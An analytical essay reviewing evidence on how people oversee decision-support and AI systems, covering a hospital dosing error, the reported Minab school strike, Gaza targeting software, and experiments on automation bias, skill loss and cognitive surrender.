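In July 2013 a nurse at a children's hospital in San Francisco gave a 16-year-old patient 38½ tablets of a common antibiotic instead of one. Robert Wachter, a physician at the university that runs the hospital, reconstructed the error in *The Digital Doctor* (2015). The hospital's ordering software accepted doses in milligrams or in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A doctor who meant 160 milligrams typed 160 into an order set to milligrams per kilogram, and the software multiplied the figure by the boy's weight of 38.6 kg. The doctor and a pharmacist both dismissed overdose alerts, as staff often did because so many were unimportant, and a robot then packed the tablets.

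The nurse found the number strange, but usually worked on a different ward and knew that this one treated children with rare diseases, so an unusual prescription seemed possible. The nurse then scanned the bar codes on the packets, and the computer's confirmation that they matched the order resolved any remaining doubt. The boy had a seizure but survived.

The nurse knew enough to notice the dose but not enough to reject it. Someone who gave this antibiotic on that ward every week would probably have remembered that patients take a tablet or two, and would have called the pharmacy. Doing so requires knowing only the usual range for such orders, not the pharmacology of the drug or the arithmetic of the order.

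Knowing the usual range is a limited safeguard. Some unusual recommendations are right, so an operator who rejects everything unfamiliar will have a high false rejection rate. Some wrong recommendations also look ordinary. If the software had proposed one tablet of a drug to which the boy was allergic, knowing the normal dose would not have helped. To catch such errors, the operator needs to remember something about the case, or at least remember to ask.

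Retrieval is also harder to test than storage, because an examiner who asks about the usual dose of an antibiotic has told the candidate what to think about. To find out whether its nurses recall what they know without a prompt, a hospital would have to include some odd orders in a training exercise, unannounced, and count how many the nurses stop.

### Memory and records

Institutions keep much of what they know in files, which hold more than any person can remember and remain available when people retire or change posts. People also tend to remember less of what they trust files to preserve. In *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011), volunteers typed trivia into a computer, and those who expected it to save the statements remembered fewer of them than those who expected it to erase them. A later team failed to replicate a different experiment from the same paper, so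 the size and generality of such effects are uncertain. Remembering less may be sensible if the file is easy to find again.

Information stored only in a file doesn't come to mind when it is needed. A physician who remembers a patient's kidney failure may think of it on seeing the recommended dose, without searching for it. If the fact is only in a file, it has no effect until someone opens the file or software connects it to the prescription. An institution can therefore have a fact on record that nobody making the decision knows.

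### The strike on the school at Minab

This seems to have happened before an attack on Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. At least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and an adjacent pharmacy. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the toll at 175 or more.

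The fullest account of what caused the strike is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which relies on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises it for a newsletter, and *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026) carries a shorter version by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV. American databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. By 2017, new walls and separate entrances seem to have cut the school off from the neighbouring base, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

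The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated its entry in the target database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

In terms of the four operations, somebody had acquired the crucial fact and the institution had stored it, but nobody retrieved it when the target came up. Correcting the error did not require difficult reasoning, because anyone who read the 2019 note alongside the database entry would have seen the conflict.

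*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that people would have looked over the targets in the last day or two before the strike, but that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt this one. A site listed as a military compound would not stand out among other military compounds. This is a strong reason not to expect too much of a reviewer's memory, since nobody can remember what stands on every plot of land in Iran.

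But a reviewer could have known that entries go out of date. According to The Decoder, American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Someone who remembered that would have had reason to ask when the picture of any fixed target was taken, and a newer picture would have shown the football pitch. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, says targeting withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 the jobs were hard to fill. If so, the military had lost many of the people likely to know this. Still, reviewers who did know it might have had no chance to use it. No civilian-harm official reviewed the site. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and according to Bloomberg's sources the Pentagon had cut the civilian-harm team at Central Command, which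 ran the campaign, from ten people to one.

Some Central Command staff also misunderstood what their software did. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and helps staff assemble and rank lists of targets. Bloomberg's sources say some personnel expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence in the files, but it did not flag the Minab file.

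A reviewer who takes the absence of a warning as a sign that a file is sound can make what psychologists call an omission error, missing a problem because an automated aid did not point it out. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured such errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, an experiment in which students monitored gauges during a simulated flight. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid and had to watch the gauges themselves. Operators must therefore also know, without the system, which checks it performs and which it leaves to people. A reviewer who wrongly believes the software has checked a file's age has no reason to check it or mark it as doubtful.

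Palantir told Bloomberg, as quoted by Erfan, that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software caused the strike. This denial is compatible with the investigators' finding about Central Command, because the software may have worked as designed while staff relied on it for something outside the design. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target.

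Much of the wider dispute about AI's role comes from treating these two claims as one. Albergotti blames the people who compiled the target list over many years, and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because an internet search could have revealed the school. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places the strike in a series that includes American attacks on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and on misidentified people there in 2021. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that AI-supported systems in the war largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, and that people may be unable to keep up. These accounts make it unlikely that AI produced the false label. Reliance on AI may still have been harmful, because people who count on software to find old errors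 may stop looking for them. The public facts also don't establish whether Maven proposed the site or only processed an entry from an existing list.

The claim that staff expected Maven to flag problems depends on unnamed officials who spoke to one news organisation, and the Pentagon has not published the investigation report that might settle it. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun. In July the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted the blame nor released any findings. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since. In September a Pentagon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the incident was still under investigation.

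### Skills that fade

Shanahan complains about an organisation that stopped employing enough experts, but experts who stay in the job can also lose what they know. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to take over when the automation fails. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than before, but they have had less practice.

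Bainbridge argued that knowledge, like manual skill, depends on use, because people retrieve something from long-term memory more easily when they use it often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute because people don't recall facts during a task if they learned them apart from it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

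In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether such losses occur in cockpits. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation the pilots could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even when they reported rarely practising. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight involves, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

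The result is directly relevant to decision support, where nearly all of the operator's work is of the second kind. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks, which suggests that time away from the task is not the whole explanation. Those who followed what the automation was doing may have kept their knowledge in use. But the study was small and did not test the pilots before they began to rely on automation. Some of them may always have been weak at navigating without a map, and people who are weak at a task may also be more likely to daydream during it.

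In the best-known medical study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after they introduced software that highlights possible polyps on the screen. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, the study compared only examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI, in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

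| | Three months before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for other factors. If adenomas were equally common in both periods, the endoscopists missed them in about one in five of the patients in whom they would have found them before.

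Critics question whether using AI weakened the endoscopists' skills. The same endoscopists did not examine the same patients twice, and *Augmentation or erosion?* lists changes in the mix of patients, seasonal variation and longer trends as other possible explanations. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. Osmani also doubted that three months is long enough to weaken a skill built up over many years.

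Another of the study's figures gives the critics some support. The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% the doctors had achieved without it. Yet *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of AI-assisted colonoscopy, reports that such software consistently raises detection in randomised trials. Either the doctors' skill had declined by more than the software could make up, or something unrelated to skill had lowered both rates. The second explanation seems at least as likely.

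*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians' unaided performance falls after they have used AI. The Polish result is therefore a reason for hospitals to measure unaided performance, but a weak basis for predicting how far that performance will fall. The result also concerns a perceptual skill, finding a growth on a moving image, and factual knowledge may fade at a different rate.

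### Skills that never form

The pilots and endoscopists in these studies had learned their work before the automation arrived. Bainbridge noticed that former manual operators likewise supervised the first generation of automated plants, which were "riding on their skills", and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills. Someone who learns a job with the system already in place may never develop them.

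Shen and Tamkin (2026), two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, studied this earlier stage in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers, most of them junior, who knew Python but had not used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had to build two small features with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the correct code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

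Participants who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had worked by hand. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining faults in code). Participants without AI had run into more errors during the task and had to resolve them, which is probably how they learned to recognise faults. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

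Quiz scores seemed to depend a good deal on how people used the assistant. Participants who handed it the whole task, or came to rely on it for every fix, mostly scored below 40%. Those who asked it conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, or asked it to explain the code it had produced, scored 65% or more. But Shen and Tamkin did not assign these styles, so the more curious or capable programmers may have chosen the ones linked to higher scores. Participants also took the quiz straight after a task of about half an hour, so the results don't show whether the gap would grow or shrink over months of work.

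A larger experiment, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025), did assign the style of use. It gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. With an ordinary chat interface, students solved 48% more of the practice problems than classmates without AI, but did 17% worse in a later exam without it. A second version removed this harm by giving hints that teachers had prepared and withholding the answers. Students with that version did even better in practice, and scored about the same in the exam as those who had never had AI.

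There is some evidence from medicine that training with decision support can help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists who had trained with polyp-detecting software with others who had trained conventionally. Those who had trained with the software had better quality measures when they later worked independently. The study was retrospective and covered six endoscopists, so one gifted trainee could have produced the result. But it isn't surprising that people would learn what polyps look like from software that points them out thousands of times. The trainee still has to look at the bowel, whereas a programmer who pastes in finished code can skip the work they would have learned from.

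An organisation has to detect faded skills and skills that never formed in different ways. When an expert's skill fades, their earlier results provide a standard for comparison, and relearning is usually quicker than learning the first time. Someone who never acquired the skill has no earlier results, and their unaided performance may stay level for ten years, so a hospital that monitors its staff only for decline would find nothing wrong. Some licensed professions require recent practice, but this addresses fading more than skills that never formed. Comparison with older colleagues would reveal the gap, but only while those colleagues are still at work.

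### Could the system count as the operator's memory?

The argument so far has assumed that a person knows something only if it is available to them without the system. In *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) gave a well-known reason to question this. They imagined two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes to the museum too.

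Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook plays the same role in his life as memory does in hers. In their view, a process that would count as thinking inside the head should still count when part of it happens outside. They don't extend this to every book or database. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can easily get at its contents, and automatically endorses what he finds there. He also endorsed each entry when he wrote it down, though they were unsure whether this condition is necessary.

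A physician who consults the same decision support system all day, finds it reliable and trusts its answers might meet the first three conditions. Testing what this physician knows without the system would then be like testing Otto without his notebook. It would show how a damaged mind performs, but little about how the intact one does. A defender of decision support can fairly ask why only what is inside the head should count as part of the mind.

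The case for retained capacity doesn't depend on whether notebooks can ever be part of a mind. Some philosophers deny that they can, and the dispute is hard to resolve. Suppose the system is part of the physician's mind. When the system is wrong, that part of the mind is wrong, and the physician needs some other part that is right to catch the error. If someone changes the museum's address in Otto's notebook to 51st Street, Otto will walk to 51st Street, whether or not the notebook counts as his memory. Kim Sterelny has objected to the extended-mind argument on related grounds. Other people can tamper with a notebook far more easily than with what is in a head, so a prudent user ought to stay on guard.

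Automatic endorsement makes the difficulty worse. The more readily an operator accepts the system's output, the better the system meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions for counting as part of the operator's memory, and the less likely the operator is to check that output.

This suggests that a record, whether in someone's memory or on paper, can serve as a check only if it doesn't depend on the system being checked. In the San Francisco case, the bar code scanner compared the tablets with the order in the computer. The order was wrong, so a match showed only that the robot had packed what the order specified. A paper note from the doctor that read "one tablet" would have exposed the error.

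The rule as stated is too strict, though, because a record, like a second source, only has to be free of the error in question. If a fault makes the software skip a patient's allergy list and recommend penicillin, a physician who opens the list will catch the error, even though the same system stored and displayed the list.

The rule must also apply to knowledge in people's heads, which can depend on the system as much as any file does. If an analyst learned what military compounds look like from one database, and that database mislabels a certain kind of school as a military compound, the analyst will remember such schools as military compounds. Removing the software would not correct the error. Clark and Chalmers are therefore right that the skull is the wrong boundary, and anyone testing what operators know without the system should also ask where they learned it.

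A notebook can't prompt its owner. Otto opens his because he wants to go to the museum and knows that the notebook contains addresses. The analyst's 2019 note was independent of the database entry and had the right answer, but nobody at Central Command had a reason to look for it. Software can supply the prompt if it draws on other information. According to The Decoder, targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person for review. This might well have worked at Minab, since according to Albergotti even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

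With such a comparison, reviewers would not have to remember which entries might be out of date. They would still have to decide whether the map or the database was right, since public maps contain plenty of mistakes. In San Francisco, the software warned of an overdose, but the doctor and the pharmacist both dismissed the warning because they had seen so many that didn't matter. To recognize that this one mattered, they would have had to stop and recall how many tablets a patient normally takes.

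## Manipulating information: reasoning about a recommendation in the time allowed

The doctor and the pharmacist in San Francisco could see the dose on the screen and presumably knew what a normal one looked like, but they did not compare the two. A person can have all the relevant information and still fail to manipulate it, because comparing, inferring and weighing take time and effort, and an operator may be short of time or have no reason to make the effort.

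Some of this reasoning is much faster than the rest. An operator can see in a moment that 38 tablets are more than one, but an inference takes longer. If software marks a man as a militant because of the people he telephones, an analyst has to think of others who would make the same calls, such as a brother or a landlord, and then look for evidence that would distinguish them from a militant. Weighing the value of a target against the risk to the family next door may take longer still. So when an organisation halves the time for each review, operators probably keep the quick comparisons and drop the slow inferences, and the log still records that a review took place.

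*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes people as having a limited "compute budget". When a task demands more than they can process, they may rely on the software's output without checking it. This can be reasonable for one unimportant recommendation, but it becomes a problem when the budget is too small for the important ones as well.

### Inherent and induced scarcity of time

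Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an operator may have too little time. Scarcity is inherent when events set the deadline, as when a missile is in flight, and induced when an organisation presses people to keep up with its software. In a hospital, scarcity is inherent for a physician treating a stroke, because brain tissue is dying, and induced for a radiologist whose manager has set a quota of scans per hour.

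A manager can relieve time pressure caused by a quota by lifting the quota. When the scarcity is inherent, as with an incoming missile, people have to do much of the reasoning beforehand. Petrov could reach a conclusion in about five minutes partly because he had already learned in training to expect that a first strike would be massive.

War blurs the distinction, because one side's choice of pace can impose a deadline on the other. A commander whose enemy strikes within seconds of finding a target may lose soldiers by deliberating for an hour. Amoroso and colleagues regard this race as a reason for regulation, since neither side can safely slow down alone. But many wartime decisions have no such deadline. A practical test is to ask what would happen if the decision took an hour longer. If the target is a fixed building that nobody is firing from, the delay often changes nothing. The question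 has become more pressing since the Iran campaign. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Lavender and Habsora in Gaza

Amoroso and colleagues illustrate induced scarcity with the Israeli military's reported use of AI in Gaza after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. One system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), identifies buildings and facilities to bomb, as The Conversation explains, and another, Lavender, marks people as suspected militants. Most of what the public knows about how officers worked with these systems comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham's reports in +972 Magazine, which rely on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

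According to the 2023 report on Habsora, automation raised the output of the military's targeting division from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. A source compared the work to a factory and said that there was no time to "delve deep into the target" and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. The output figures are better supported than the rest because Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, publicly gave nearly the same figures when discussing the fighting in May 2021.

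Abraham then reported on the second system in *‘Lavender’* in April 2024. According to a passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. One source reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. Officers did this although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

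The Israeli military disputes this account. It says the computer's output is only advisory and people make the key decisions (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). In a statement to the *Guardian*, it denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives, described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a directive can require an independent examination and officers can still give the target only a glance. The 20 seconds is one officer's description of personal habit, and others may have taken longer.

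If the figures are right, 100 of every 1,000 people on the list were there by mistake, and checking each person's sex would have caught only the women among them. Abraham's sources described other mistakes: men who shared a name and nickname with a militant, militants' relatives, police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled a militant's, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. The check would miss most of these. To catch them, an officer would have to compare the name with an address, or ask who had the phone last year. Intelligence officers know how to do this and presumably had some of the material, but the reported routine left them no time.

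Reviewers could have spent longer than 20 seconds on each person, even with a list this long. Nover reports that the *Guardian* put the number of people Lavender had identified as potential targets at 37,000. At 20 seconds each, one person could review them all in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the work would take about 6,200 hours, which 20 officers working ten hours a day could finish in a month. Ten minutes may still be too little for a decision to kill someone, but the comparison suggests that the shortage of time was largely the result of a choice about pace.

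Amoroso and colleagues add psychological explanations to the account of incentives. Kahneman observed that people build the best story they can from the information in front of them and neglect what is missing, which he summed up as "what you see is all there is". An officer reviewing a target list usually does not see the reasons against an entry. Subordinates also tend to copy superiors who treat the software's advice leniently. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them on the officers concerned, and it may be enough to say that people do what their superiors measure.

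### Early warning of a nuclear attack

Missile warning is a clear case of inherent scarcity, and AI seems to offer a great deal there. If software interprets the sensor data faster, leaders should have more of the short time before impact left in which to decide. Amoroso and colleagues argue that the gain may be an illusion:

1. Excellent average accuracy does not rule out an occasional false alarm, and nobody can predict when one will occur.
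2. A false alarm could lead to an unjustified nuclear strike, so people must check each alarm before leaders act on it.
3. Checking takes time. Machine learning adds to it, because such software can make mistakes that no person would make, and because its reasons are hard to reconstruct.
4. The time spent on checking may therefore cancel the time that faster processing saved, or exceed it.

Even accurate software needs checking, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million. The software never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. When the alarm sounds, it is still about 100 times as likely to be false as real. It would also take decades of operation to confirm that the false alarm rate was that low.

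The last step is less certain, because older warning systems, including Petrov's, needed checking too. The net gain depends on how much more checking the new software needs than the old. If an alarm arrives three minutes sooner and takes two extra minutes to verify, leaders gain a minute. If it takes five extra minutes, they lose two. Amoroso and colleagues don't estimate the time saved or the extra checking time, and claim only that the gain may disappear. Some checking can also happen while leaders are conferring, and software might speed up the comparison of satellite and radar data. Still, their argument refutes the simple promise of more time, which counts the minutes saved in processing but ignores those spent on verification.

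### What people do with wrong advice

Researchers cannot easily observe how much an officer in a bunker or a targeting cell reasons about a recommendation, but they can give people wrong advice and count how often those people follow it.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), volunteers played drone operators. They saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. The volunteer said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, chose again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, volunteers reversed their judgment in 58.3% of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 people, and in 67.3% in an online experiment with 423. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from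 65.0% to 41.3% online.

Given what the volunteers believed, it was reasonable for them to change their minds when the robot disagreed. They had only a hazy memory of the symbols and could not look at them again, they never learned whether their earlier answers had been right, and their confidence averaged about 55 out of 100. Those in the online experiment also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They were wrong to think the robot competent, but they had little way of finding that out. The experiment is therefore evidence of how readily people trust a machine without a track record, even one that has told them it can make mistakes. It is weaker evidence about how people reason, because the task gave them so little to reason about.

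Radiologists can look at the image for as long as they like. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded how suspicious each one looked. They saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly:

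| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The table does not show how these radiologists would have done without suggestions, so the gap between its columns combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad. Another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, did include that baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that wrong advice made their diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that people defer more as a recommendation becomes harder to verify.

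Experience with AI has a less straightforward effect than experience with the task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national security context, with help from a human or an AI adviser. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on AI might therefore move a sceptical novice into the group most prone to automation bias. This is conjecture, because the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

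*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had taken such a course, with 20 hours on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wanted. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. That half scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors did not affect scores on the three cases without them, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

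These physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, so a lack of time cannot be the main explanation. The effect of the course is unknown because every participant had taken it.

In all these experiments, the researchers made the advice wrong far more often than a good system would be. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports on errors that occurred naturally. Pathologists made diagnoses with and without a new AI model, which was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Only 12 readings, a tenth of those with errors, met a strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. This is a much smaller share than the experiments with planted errors would suggest. The pathologists may not have caught all of the other 108 errors, since they might have made some of the same mistakes unaided. But planted errors can be unusually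 tempting, and figures from experiments that use them do not predict how many patients a deployed system will harm.

### Cognitive surrender

A physician who follows wrong advice may lack the knowledge to reject it. That explanation is less likely when someone gets a puzzle wrong. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents. Anyone who can add knows enough to solve it, so the puzzle tests almost only the ability to manipulate information.

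Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), gave people seven puzzles of this type. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. They opened the chatbot for about half the puzzles, and when they did and it gave a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 79.8% of the time.

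Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person accepts the AI's answer without critically evaluating it and lets it replace their own reasoning. They contrast it with offloading, in which the person keeps reasoning and uses the AI as an aid.

The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and people without a chatbot got more than half the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure of the harm. The researchers also inferred surrender from the answers, so someone who read the chatbot's short rationale carefully and was convinced would count as having surrendered. More troubling, participants with a chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without, although the chatbot was set to be wrong about half the time.

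The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the limit reduced correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. It did not reliably change how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers. This seems to count against the idea that haste makes people defer, but a pooled analysis of all the experiments gives a fuller picture. It covers the cases in which a participant consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer:

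| | All conditions | 30-second limit | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the wrong answer | 73.2% | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Rejected it and gave the right answer | 19.7% | 6.2% | 37.1% |
| Rejected it and gave another wrong answer | 7.1% | 13.8% | about 5% |

Under the time limit, participants adopted somewhat more wrong answers, and about two thirds of those who rejected one gave a different wrong answer instead. A catch rate would count all these rejections as successes. Rejecting bad advice may be enough when the decision is whether to strike a building, but a physician who rejects a wrong dose still has to find the right one, and haste seems to do the most damage to the ability to find the right answer.

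The last column comes from a third experiment, with 450 people, in which some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. Their catch rate was 42.3% and their false rejection rate was 7.8%, compared with 20.0% and 12.4% for participants without these incentives. They were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. By the formula for a second opinion, their approval of an answer multiplied the odds that it was right by about 1.6, compared with 1.1 for the others.

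This is good evidence that people often have reasoning ability that they do not use. By contrast, the incentives in the reported Gaza routine rewarded volume. The experiment combined payment with feedback, though, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Few operators learn within seconds whether they were right, and a commander may never learn. Even with payment and feedback, participants followed most of the wrong answers.

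### Explanations and citations

If the software gave its reasons, an operator could check them instead of reasoning from scratch, but early results were disappointing. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from a deliberately biased AI model. The advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not restore it.

Language models can explain their output in sentences, which should be easier to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Some had no help. The others saw output from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications,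 or step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The other formats raised it by 5.0 and 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their figures give that explanation little support. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they saw step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% if they saw only the answer. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. In the cases where the model did equally well in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. Much of the gain may therefore have come from better advice, and from radiologists'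 greater readiness to accept it when it was right.

The list of five was the least effective at preventing errors. Radiologists who saw it adopted its top diagnosis 80.0% of the time when the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong. This is surprising, because physicians learn to list alternatives to avoid settling on one too early. Perhaps the software's list makes it seem that someone has already considered the alternatives.

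Citations have a similar drawback. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians, nearly all qualified dermatologists, to answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the AI's help, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

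The physicians also judged whether each source supported the AI's answer. When their own answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept theirs in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the apparent support at random, so the errors that seemed supported may also have been harder to resist for other reasons. Still, these physicians had reasoned first and then read and assessed the evidence, as a careful operator should. "Surrender" is a poor description of what happened when some of them gave up a correct answer because the evidence misled them, and telling them to think harder would not obviously help. They needed to know enough about the disease to see that the source did not settle the question.

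### Forced reflection and delay

Other remedies change the procedure so that people have to think before they can accept the advice. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions, and medicine and aviation used them long before AI, as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that these methods, such as having people make their own judgment first or wait for the advice to appear, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did.

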